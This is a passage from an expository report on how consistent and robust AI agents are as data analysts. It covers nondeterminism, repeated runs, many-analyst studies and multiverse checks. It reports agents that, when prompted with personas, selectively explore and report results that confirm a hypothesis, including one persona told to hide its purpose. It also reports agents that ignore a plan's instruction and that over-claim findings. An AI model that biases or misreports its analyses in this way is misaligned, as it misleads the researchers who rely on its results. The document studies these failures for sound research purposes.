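Rerunning saved code repeats every choice the agent made when it wrote the code, so it can't reveal whether another reasonable choice would have led to a different conclusion. A broader test is to start the agent afresh with the same instructions and data, and let it plan the analysis and write the code again. Researchers tried this in several experiments in 2026, and the runs sometimes gave opposite answers.

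### Why identical instructions give different results

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every possible next token i, it calculates a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours high scores. Suppose an agent has written "I will measure trading volume in", and the only plausible continuations are "dollars", with a score of 2.0, and "shares", with 1.8. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 55% and 45%. At 0.1, they are 88% and 12%. At zero, the software always picks "dollars".

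Temperature zero should therefore give the same text every time, but often it doesn't. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, name three other causes of variation that remain when sampling is off:

- Rounding: the order of additions slightly affects the scores, as in any large calculation on a GPU. Providers usually process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse them.
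- Expert routing: many large models contain separate sub-networks, or "experts", and send each token to only a few of them. A tiny numerical change can send a token to a different expert.
- Silent updates: a provider may change the model behind a name without telling its users.

Answers can also vary between runs when the agent searches the web, because pages and search rankings change. Saving the retrieved pages in the run record at least lets a checker see whether the agent read the same material in both runs.

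Coqueret and colleagues conclude that researchers generally can't reproduce a commercial model's output exactly. Running an open model on their own computers gives them more control, but the output still depends on the hardware and software. Making an agent perfectly repeatable would not make it more accurate. At temperature zero, the agent in the example above would always choose dollars, and nobody would see that shares was almost as likely.

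A single different token can matter a lot because the agent builds on what it has already written. Once it has chosen dollars, it will probably load the prices, write code for dollar volume and interpret the results in those terms.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) saw small early choices carry through in this way. They asked six models to write code that analysed 3,718 government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The code had to combine 12 annual files, identify reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each department and year, and test whether the rate was related to the number of appointments. They ran each model ten times with every combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

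Results differed between runs with identical settings, even at temperature zero. Most of the differences arose during data preparation. For example, the instructions did not specify how to break ties when sorting records, or how to handle the 1.5% of records that named no organisation. These choices affected which appointments counted as reappointments and which records reached the final analysis, so the estimates fell into distinct clusters. Most runs found no significant relationship, as did a human analysis, but a few produced results that could have led to the opposite conclusion.

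Cui and Alexander conclude that a single AI-generated analysis is not enough, and that researchers should run the task several times and look at the distribution of results. Unlike agents, the models they tested could not inspect intermediate results and revise their code. This ability could make agents' results more consistent, but it also gives agents more choices to make.

### What 150 agents found in the same data

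*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) tested agents that could explore the data for themselves. Gao and Xiao gave 150 copies of Claude Code the same record of trades and quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The data covered 2015 to 2024 and had more than 7 billion rows. Each agent estimated the yearly change in six features of the market and wrote a report. The median run took 53 minutes and cost $3.17, so ten runs would cost about $32.

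The agents worked in isolation. This precaution was necessary because agents in a trial without it had looked at each other's output.

The table gives the median of the 150 estimates and their interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half. The last two columns show the range after two rounds of feedback.

| Feature of the market | Median change, % per year | Range, working alone | Range after AI peer review | Range after seeing top reports |
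|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread (the trading firm's gross profit) | 4.75 | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

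Economists call this kind of spread a nonstandard error, because it comes from the analysts' choices rather than from sampling the data. The clearest case is trading volume, which 90 agents measured in dollars and 60 in shares. The first group found growth of about 6% a year and the second found a decline of about 5%, with almost identical estimates within each group. Both answers can be right, because the price of SPY roughly doubled over the period.

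The experiment used 100 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 of Claude Opus 4.6. The difference between the models does not explain the split over volume, because the Sonnet agents alone divided exactly in half. Two Sonnet runs with the same instructions therefore had about an even chance of reporting opposite trends.

By contrast, the instructions defined the quoted spread, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen. Much of the variation elsewhere came from the question's wording, so a researcher who sees a split like the one over volume should first check whether the question needs rewording.

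Gao and Xiao then tested whether feedback would make the agents agree more. Two AI reviewers criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, they did so in different directions, and the overall spread hardly changed.

Next, every agent saw the five reports with the highest ratings. This had a much larger effect but didn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate. For volume, the top reports differed, and 136 of the 150 agents switched to a different measure. Of the 90 that had used dollars, 78 changed to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares changed to dollars. For volatility, 96% of the agents adopted a separate adjustment for 2020 and 2022 that they had seen in the top reports. Their estimates fell from about 3% a year to about 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on another choice in the calculation.

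The agents seem to have imitated the examples without judging whether the change was justified. Agreement between runs that saw the same example is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between isolated runs.

### Comparison with human teams

The design came from a 2024 study by Albert Menkveld and colleagues, in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about European futures trading. Feedback reduced the spread of their estimates by 47% over four stages. Gao and Xiao caution against comparing the two studies directly because they used different data and shared only one hypothesis.

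In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) made 158 runs of GPT-5.2 on the same hypotheses and data as the human teams. The data were confidential, so the model received only a description of them and wrote code that ran on the researchers' computers.

The AI runs produced fewer extreme estimates than the human teams. For five of the six hypotheses, the AI runs had a narrower range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. For market efficiency, that range was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 27.3 for the human teams. The middle half of the AI estimates spanned a narrower range for only three hypotheses.

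The AI estimates also centred on different values from the human estimates on some of the more complex questions. For example, the median change in clients' trading revenue was 1.0% a year for the AI runs and zero for the human teams, so more runs of the same model would not have converged on the human figure. Huang and colleagues don't claim that the human figure is correct.

One reason is that most of the AI runs estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend, while the human teams used a wider mix of methods. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment also fitted a linear trend, though some took logarithms first, and the wording of their instructions may have encouraged this choice. When runs agree because the model tends to use the same method, they don't count as independent checks on the result.

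### Measuring agreement on a yes-or-no question

Suppose that a researcher runs an agent ten times, and eight runs support a hypothesis. The share of agreeing runs is 80%, but another ten runs might give a different share. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the long-run share. With n runs, an observed share p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

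If an agent gives the same answer in 8 out of 10 runs, the interval is about 49% to 94%, so the agent may give this answer nearly every time or only about half the time. With 80 out of 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

The interval describes how often this agent would support the hypothesis if it received the same instructions and data. It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

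Another useful measure is the chance that two runs disagree:

2p(1 − p)

If an agent answers yes with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because yes then no and no then yes each have probability p(1 − p). When p is 0.8, the runs disagree 32% of the time. The maximum is 50%, when p is 0.5, as with the Sonnet agents' choice between dollars and shares.

The researcher should set the number of runs in advance and count those that crash. In Cui and Alexander's experiment, one combination of model and prompt produced a final estimate in only 33 of 40 attempts. If difficult choices tend to cause crashes, the completed runs will make the agent look more consistent than it is.

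*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured agreement on simulated data, where the right answer was known. Each agent received 700 months of investment returns and eight possible predictors, and had to say whether it could forecast later returns better than the historical average. Liu ran the agents three times on each of 40 datasets. Half contained no signal, and half contained a predictor that explained 1% of the variation in returns.

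| Agent | All three runs agreed, no signal | All three runs agreed, weak signal | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | 47% |

Liu reports the last column for the three stronger models. The figure for Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, is calculated from the other columns. Qwen's three runs were not unanimous on 70% of the datasets overall. When three yes-or-no answers are not unanimous, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the pairwise disagreement rate is two-thirds of 70%, or about 47%. Qwen's answers were therefore not much more consistent than coin tosses, since two tosses differ 50% of the time and three all match 25% of the time.

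The differences between the stronger models are less certain. Each percentage in the middle columns comes from 20 datasets, so 85% and 70% differ by only three datasets.

The study also shows one way to look for silent updates. OpenAI supplied Sol and Terra under names without a version date, so Liu later repeated the original instructions on 110 datasets with no signal. Sol claimed to find a useful forecast in 20% of them, up from 16% the first time, and Terra in 41%, down from 44%. These changes are too small to be a clear sign of an update.

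### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Some tasks have a right answer or a test that the work must pass. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent run, its chances over k runs are:

At least one success: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Success every time: pᵏ

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of five independent runs, it is almost certain to succeed at least once but has only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. Readers need to know which of these two probabilities a paper reports.

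The formulas apply to one task at a time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. The average pass rate was 19.3%. The agent passed 24 tasks (28%) at least once and 12 (14%) every time, whereas putting that average into the formulas gives about 66% and 0.03%. The average combines some tasks that the agent could do reliably with many that it could hardly do at all.

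### A stable finder or a stable finding

An agent can make about the same number of discoveries on each run without making the same ones. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested agents on simulated systems, such as an ecosystem with hidden resources. The agent has a budget for experiments and must write equations that describe the system. It solves the system if its equations predict the results of new experiments accurately enough.

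Four agents attempted the same systems three times:

| Agent | Systems | Solved in each attempt | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 11, 13, 13 | 16 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 9, 8, 12 | 14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 18, 18, 16 | 25 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 17, 16, 15 | 22 | 10 |

The totals for DeepSeek and Gemini barely changed, so one attempt at all 80 systems gives a good idea of how capable these agents are. But every agent repeated its success on only half, or slightly fewer, of the systems it had solved at least once. Sediqin and colleagues found the same proportion, 12 out of 24, on very different tasks. A benchmark score can therefore be stable even when an agent fails to repeat many of its individual successes.

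Overall agreement can also make an agent look better than it is. DeepSeek had the same outcome in all three attempts on 66 of the 80 systems, but on 55 of those it failed every time.

Not all of this variation came from the agents. Each attempt had new random measurement noise, and the agents could choose different experiments, so they did not analyse identical data. The test is closer to repeating a laboratory investigation than to giving an analyst the same dataset twice.

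Researchers can summarise the difference between a stable finder and a stable finding by splitting the variance of the scores into two parts. Between-task variance reflects differences between tasks, for example because some are harder. Within-task variance reflects differences between runs on the same task. The between-task share is:

ρ = between-task variance ÷ (between-task variance + within-task variance)

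For the 87 tasks of Sediqin and colleagues, the two variances were 0.143 and 0.040, so ρ was 0.78 and the other 22% of the variance came from differences between runs. In Liu's experiment, differences between runs accounted for 26% of the variance in Opus 5.5's verdicts, 41% in Sol's and 46% in Terra's.

These shares depend on the choice of tasks. If many of a benchmark's tasks are either trivial or impossible for an agent, ρ will be high even if the agent is erratic on the rest. Consistent failure raises ρ as much as consistent success does, so an agent with a higher ρ is not necessarily better. In Ji and colleagues' results, a closely related measure was higher for DeepSeek (0.66) than for GPT-6-Astra (0.45), largely because DeepSeek failed so consistently.

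Measurements of stability are uncertain. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet five times on the 87 tasks, its results moved between pass, partial credit and fail on 25% of them. In a separate set of five runs on 50 of those tasks, the figure was 46%. Five runs can expose some unstable results, but they can't show that the others are stable.

### Combining numerical estimates

When the result is a number, a paper usually reports its standard error, which describes how much the estimate would vary if the researcher drew a new sample of data. The spread between runs adds to this uncertainty. Suppose that the standard error is 0.02 and that the estimates from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.03. If the two sources of error are independent, the combined uncertainty of one run is:

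√(0.02² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.036

A paper that reported only the standard error would understate the uncertainty by almost half.

Averaging k runs reduces the spread between runs but not the sampling error, because every run uses the same data:

√(0.02² + 0.03² ÷ k)

With nine runs, the uncertainty falls to about 0.022. Even with a thousand, it would stay at about 0.02.

Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share. If every run omits the same necessary correction and this raises the estimate by 0.05, the average will be 0.05 too high no matter how many runs are included, and adding runs will only make the wrong answer look more precise.

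Liu's datasets without a signal show that errors can recur across runs. Opus 5.5 claimed to have found a useful forecast in 34% of them, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test. Its three runs usually agreed, and most of the variation in its verdicts came from differences between datasets, so a misleading pattern in a dataset was likely to cause a false alarm in more than one run. A majority vote would remove some of these false alarms, but not those that most runs share.

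Plotting the estimates before averaging them is also useful. The 150 estimates of trading volume would average to growth of roughly 2% a year, which describes neither the value of the trades nor the number of shares. When the estimates form separate groups, the researcher should report each group and explain what separates them.

### When one good run is enough

A reasonable objection is that discovery needs only one good run. In the earlier example, one of the twenty attempts at a proof succeeded, and that was enough.

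The objection is right when someone can check the product without relying on the run that produced it. Cui and Alexander similarly argue that if a program passes suitable tests, it doesn't matter how many earlier attempts failed. The equations in Ji and colleagues' benchmark are another example, because new experiments can test them directly.

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to defend judging agents by their best run. Each agent had 12 hours to improve a published machine learning model for a scientific problem, and a separate agent then tested the result on data the first had not seen. To measure variation between runs, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six problems.

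The larger improvements from ordinary engineering recurred in every run. On a genomics problem, the gains were between 5.8% and 6.4%. On a problem involving images of Mars, they were between 44.3% and 47.6%, mostly from switching to a stronger existing model. A small gain on an astronomy problem was less dependable. Three runs improved the model by less than 1%, and the fourth made it slightly worse.

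The results varied far more on a problem about power flow in electricity grids. The largest improvements depended on a less obvious idea, changing what the model was trained to minimise. The agent found this idea in two runs, reducing the error by 64.4% and 65.3%, and missed it in the other two, where the reductions were 32.5% and 29.4%. The average reduction of 47.9% is not close to any of the four results.

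For someone who wants a better model of the grid, the two weaker runs only wasted resources, because the better models exist and anyone can test them again on new data. But the variation matters for planning how many runs to do. If half of all runs find the idea, four runs have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. Two successes in four runs are also compatible with a true rate of only 15%, which would lower that chance to about 48%. The contrast between engineering and insight is plausible, but it rests on a single insight-driven problem, so it needs testing on others.

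If several runs are compared on the same test data, the best run's score will tend to be too high, because that run was probably a little lucky. Testing the chosen model once more on fresh data gives a fairer estimate.

The objection fails when the run itself is the evidence. If an agent reports that trading volume fell, no separate product shows that it chose the right measure. Choosing the "best" of ten such analyses would mean choosing the conclusion someone prefers. The researcher should instead report all ten, including how many disagreed and why.

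Many results combine a product with a claim about it, and the two should be judged separately. In Liu's study, the product is a forecasting model, which can be tested on later returns, and the claim is the agent's statement that the model will beat the historical average. When Opus 5.5 made this claim, its model beat the average in 41% of cases. The figures for Sol and Terra were 48% and 35%. A researcher could reasonably keep a model that passes such a test, even if the other runs found nothing, but should not accept the agent's confidence in place of the test.

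## Measuring how far the answer depends on the choices made

Repeated runs show which choices an agent tends to make. A result may also depend on choices the agent rarely makes, or on which of many analyses someone decided to report. To test for this dependence, a checker needs to run a wide range of reasonable analyses and see where the reported result falls among their results.

### Why one dataset can give many answers

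An analysis path is one complete set of choices that leads from a dataset to a conclusion, including the variables, exclusions, model and statistical test. The number of paths grows quickly with the number of choices. Seven choices with three reasonable options each give 3⁷ = 2,187 paths.

In the best-known demonstration, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams of human analysts whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. Every team had the same data on 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. The teams had to decide, for example, whether to adjust for a player's position and how to allow for referees who give more red cards than others. They used 21 different combinations of control variables.

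Twenty teams found that players with darker skin received significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant relationship. The median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were about 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences.

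That range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Of the 29 estimates, 24 were between 1.0 and 1.5, and the highest had a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 78.66. *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2021) reanalysed the project and argued that the main cause of the spread was an unclear research question. But the problem extends beyond that one study. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance.

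It can also be hard to say which analyses are defensible. The red-card dataset gave only each player's current club and league, although some of the red cards dated from years earlier. Ten teams adjusted for club or league, which seems sensible in principle. The organisers asked these teams to repeat their analyses without the two variables and let them decide which version to submit.

### Telling agents what to look for

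With AI agents, researchers can change an analyst's attitude and keep everything else the same. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* with three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys that included questions about television news. They used four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) and told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate.

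Each agent received one of five personas, which are descriptions of the analyst's attitude:

- Negative: the hypothesis is probably false.
- Standard: no stated opinion.
- Positive: the hypothesis is true, and the data should confirm it.
- Confirmation-seeking: search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in favour.
- Strongly confirmation-seeking: maximise the evidence in favour by any means, and don't mention the purpose of the exercise in the report.

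The agents completed 4,946 runs. An AI auditor read the full transcript of each one and passed 3,303 (67%). The share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose steadily from the negative persona to the strongly confirmation-seeking one. The difference between these two personas was 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming trial.

The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with the two confirmation-seeking personas, compared with 21% to 23% for the other personas. The rejections narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

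Most of the 66-point shift came from telling agents to search for support, rather than from giving them a prior belief. The negative and positive personas differed only in their expectations, and their results differed modestly. Mentioning a hunch to an agent is therefore much less risky than asking it to find evidence for the hunch.

### Opposite conclusions that both pass review

A belief has more influence when the agent can try many analyses before choosing one. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing beliefs about four questions:

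- Does immigration affect support for the welfare state?
- Does coffee affect health?
- Does social media affect teenagers' mental health?
- Is the balance of two groups of gut bacteria related to body weight?

There were 20 agents for each belief, which gave 160 reports. Every agent was told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to favour a result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

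The two camps reached different conclusions on all four questions. For the immigration question, 42 human teams with known views on immigration had already analysed the same survey data. They estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams were 2.8 percentage points apart. The gap between the agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

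The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap between agents with opposing beliefs shrank to 0.8 points but did not disappear. Opposing beliefs can therefore produce opposing results even when there is no real link in the data.

An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, found no serious methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed a sample of 40, and 31 of those reports (78%) passed with at least two of their three reviewers. Reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99, so they could not tell how the agent had selected it.

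These pass rates are weaker evidence of quality than they seem. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer matched the human majority on only 28 of the 40 reports, while a reviewer who passed everything would have matched it on 31. The AI reviewer also passed the two camps at similar rates, which shows that this kind of review is a poor defence against selective reporting.

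### How the bias entered

Because the software logged all 100 models from each run, Miao and colleagues could see when the two camps separated. In the first round, the camps' average results were almost identical. The gap grew over the next nine rounds as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next (exploration bias), and it grew again when they chose their main findings (selection bias). Both biases contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

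The near-identical first round may help to explain why beliefs alone had only a modest effect in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. The agents with opposing beliefs had to fit 100 models and pick one, and their instructions reminded them of their perspective at the start of every round. The agents in the Bertran experiment did not have to search through 100 models. The experiment with opposing beliefs therefore shows what can happen in a long search, but it doesn't measure how much a belief affects an ordinary analysis.

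The agents' notes show how exploration can become biased without any obvious mistake. Early models showed a small negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. An anti-immigration agent treated this as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained it and planned further adjustments. Either response is reasonable, but an agent that questions only unwelcome results will tend towards the answer it expects.

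The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Models tended to give negative results when they used the share of residents born abroad and positive results when they used the rate of new migration. Pro-immigration agents used the rate of new migration more often.

Choosing which results to report can also have a large effect, even when the exploration stays the same. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post for programmers, describes a study in which wording that invited confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. According to the post, the agent kept the same statistical analysis but changed which results it reported.

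### The m-value

A p-value applies to one fixed analysis and doesn't account for the others that someone could have reported. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value", to account for these alternatives. It is the probability that an analysis path applied to the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one.

To estimate it, they use a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. This version keeps the data and samples different analyses:

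1. A language model writes several personas for the question, with opposing beliefs and a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data, and the software records every model they fit.
3. One AI system repairs statistical errors in the recorded analyses, and another rejects those that still have a serious flaw.
4. The remaining results form a reference distribution.
5. The checker counts how many of them are at least as extreme as the reported result.

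Suppose that an agent reports that a tutoring programme raised test scores by 6 points. In this invented case, the checker collects 400 acceptable paths, and 12 of them give an increase of 6 points or more. If the claim was always that tutoring raises scores, only increases count as extreme:

m = 12 ÷ 400 = 0.03

If the agent would have reported a large change in either direction, the checker should use the two-sided version, which doubles the smaller tail:

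m = 2 × min(share of paths at or below the result, share at or above it) = 2 × 0.03 = 0.06

The version matters here because only the first value is below 0.05. A paper should say which one it uses.

The m-value is also an estimate. If the 400 paths were independent, the true one-sided value could plausibly be between about 0.017 and 0.052. But paths from the same run tend to be similar. If all 12 extreme results came from one agent, leaving out that agent would reduce the count to zero. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

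Tutoring may still have an effect even if the m-value is small. If the median of the 400 estimates is 2 points, the programme may well help, but probably by less than 6 points.

### What the human analyses looked like

Miao and colleagues used this method to judge 897 analyses that the 42 human teams had reported on immigration and welfare. The reference distribution contained 4,392 paths and cost about $100 to produce. They used the two-sided m-value and compared Z-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors.

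If the human analyses had been random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% of them, or about 45, would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, or about 121. Among statistically significant results, which are naturally more extreme, 40% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' analyses.

Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting, but there are other possible explanations. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The agents' paths had also gone through a repair and review process that the human analyses had not. An analysis that underestimates its standard error will have an extreme Z-statistic even if nobody selected it. Each team also supplied an average of 21 analyses, so a few teams with unusual habits could account for many of the 121.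 The human results were more extreme than the agents', but the 13.5% doesn't measure how much of the difference came from selection.

### What an m-value can miss

An m-value depends on which model samples the paths. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with GPT-5.4, the new m-values ranked the human analyses in nearly the same order. The two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the analyses. That is good agreement, but the other 7% is about 63 analyses, a large number compared with the 121 that the first version flagged.

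Other data show larger differences between model families. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave their stock market questions to 35 OpenAI Codex agents as well as the 150 Claude agents. Only one Codex agent measured trading volume in dollars, as most of the Claude agents had, and it also found growth, of 5.8% a year. The same finding would therefore look ordinary among results from Claude agents but unusual among those from Codex agents. Using several model families helps, but it still leaves out any analysis that none of them would try.

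An unusual path can also be the right one. In the invented skin cancer study, an agent that kept each patient's pictures together would have avoided the data leak and reported about 70% instead of 94%. Unless the review had removed the flawed paths, that result would have a tiny m-value even though it was the only correct one.

A large m-value also does not mean that the analyses gave consistent results. In the immigration data, the middle 95% of the agents' Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. A positive result with a Z-statistic of 2.5 would not count as extreme, even though 71% of the paths gave a negative estimate. The m-value shows whether a result is typical of a distribution, so readers also need to see how wide that distribution is.

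### Listing the paths in advance

Gao and Xiao avoid some of these problems by listing the choices before anyone sees a result. One agent proposes options for each choice. A second rates them as valid, questionable or invalid, and specifies how to test for significance. A third runs the selected combinations, and a fourth reviews the code.

They applied this method to ten published papers, mostly on information systems, at a median cost of $56 per paper. They report the share of analyses with the same direction as the published result and the share that are also statistically significant, rather than an m-value. In one paper, all 216 analyses had the published direction, but only 30% were significant. In another, 78% of the analyses had the opposite direction.

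The list can still be incomplete. When GPT-5.6-Sol repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For another paper, 46% of its analyses supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% the first time. In the repeat, GPT-5.6-Sol never proposed a correction for existing trends that every analysis had included the first time.

A result can be invalid even when many analyses support it. For one paper, 91 of 192 analyses supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an apparent effect before the event that was supposed to have caused it. The groups had probably differed from the start, and most of the analyses shared the problem.

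### Auditing one choice at a time

If a reviewer can only pass or fail a whole analysis, they may reject an otherwise sound one because of a single bad choice. A reviewer who reads hundreds of analyses separately may also miss a questionable choice that occurs in many of them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool for examining the choices themselves.

ForkSCOPE starts with finished analyses and doesn't need a list of choices. A language model finds each decision in the code and links it to any text that describes it. The tool then groups decisions that do the same thing into an option, and groups competing options into a fork. The model treats two options as competing if a competent analyst couldn't sensibly do both in one script. A person settles doubtful cases and can trace every option back to the lines of code.

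To find the forks that analysts really disagree about, the tool calculates the effective number of options:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of analyses that chose option i, with "never faced this choice" counted as an option. An even split between two options gives an effective number of 2, while a 90/10 split gives about 1.2. A fork is pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and its effective number is above 1.5.

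Balaji and colleagues applied the tool to 223 analyses of the red-card data: 204 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents from the experiment with five personas, and 19 by human teams. It found 317 forks, of which 17 were pivotal. The agents' verdicts were most strongly associated with the method of calculating standard errors, and also with the treatment of players with a medium skin tone. These associations may not be causal, because nobody assigned the choices at random. A statistical model based on 36 of the forks predicted only about 29% of the variation in the verdicts.

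The tool also found that about 7% to 9% of the decisions were in the code but not in the accompanying text, so a reader of the reports would miss them. This figure is uncertain, since it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model did the reading.

The total of 317 forks is also approximate, since repeating the grouping on identical input gave between 281 and 317. The common forks were much more stable, and all 18 forks reached by at least a quarter of the analyses reappeared in a second full build. Processing the 223 analyses cost $804, so the tool is better suited to important questions than to routine checks.

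ForkSCOPE doesn't show whether an option would raise or lower a result, so that people deciding which choices are reasonable are less likely to favour those that give the answer they want.

### What to report

A paper should report the distribution of results as well as its headline result. For the tutoring study, it could report that 340 of the 400 paths showed an improvement, that the median was 2 points, and that the headline figure of 6 points was near the top of the distribution. It should also report which agents and models produced the paths, and how many paths the review removed.

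The paper should include the exact prompts, along with any persona and any feedback between rounds. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose prompts in the same way as code and data. Their strongest persona, for example, told the agent to hide the purpose of the exercise, and a reader of the finished report would have no reliable way to discover that instruction.

Finally, the paper should state the rule for choosing the headline result and when the researchers set it. They might report the first analysis in a dated plan, or the median of all the analysis paths that pass review. The same applies to choosing the best of many training runs. A fixed rule keeps researchers from choosing the headline after they see the results, but an agent can still bias the set of paths by exploring in one direction. It is safer to fix the list of paths in advance too. If the researchers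 change the rule after seeing the results, they should report the headline result under both versions.

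## Checking the method for errors that reruns cannot show

Trying many analyses can show how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, but it can't expose a mistake that all the analyses share. In September 2026, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, by Wu, Fu and colleagues, reported several such mistakes in medical analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Wu and colleagues gave the agent public data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration at a London hospital. An earlier study had published its results and code, so they had a reference analysis. They used the agent in three modes, from a chat window to near-complete autonomy. In each mode, it had three tasks: to propose research questions, to plan and carry out an analysis, and to carry out a plan the researchers had written. They ran each combination of mode and task three times independently, for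 a total of 27 runs, 18 of which called for an analysis.

All 17 completed analyses gave a median time to reach good vision of 2.03 or 2.04 years, but some errors were just as consistent. When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, including all six runs in the two less autonomous modes. In those six, the code used a strict inequality, such as "more than" where it needed "at least", and dropped 184 eyes on the boundary. Anyone who repeated the run in either mode would have got the same wrong count.

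Giving the agent the researchers' own plan mostly fixed this error, but a new one appeared. All eight completed runs included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the plan instructed the agent to leave it out and gave the reason. Four of these runs also underestimated the effect of better starting vision, with hazard ratios of 1.22 to 1.26. The reference analysis gave 1.43, meaning that eyes with five letters' better vision at the start reached good vision at a 43% higher rate.

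A good plan therefore does not guarantee good code. The agent's most detailed plan also excluded the injection count, but the code included it. A checker should compare the formula in the code with the plan, and the number of rows analysed with the number expected.

The reference analysis also had weaknesses. A single hazard ratio assumes that an effect stays constant over time, and later tests showed that several variables violated this assumption. None of the agent's original runs tested it. When Wu and colleagues asked for diagnostic tests, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs, so explicitly asking for such tests is worthwhile. The study covers only one dataset and one model, but it shows why neither repetition nor agreement with a published analysis is enough to show that a method is sound.

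### Isolating four common faults

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, September 2025) tested two open-source research agents that can write complete papers, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. It looked for four faults in their methods: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing them. Both agents ran on models that are now well out of date.

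The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have seen the answers in their training data. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Because the researchers controlled the data, they could change one condition at a time.

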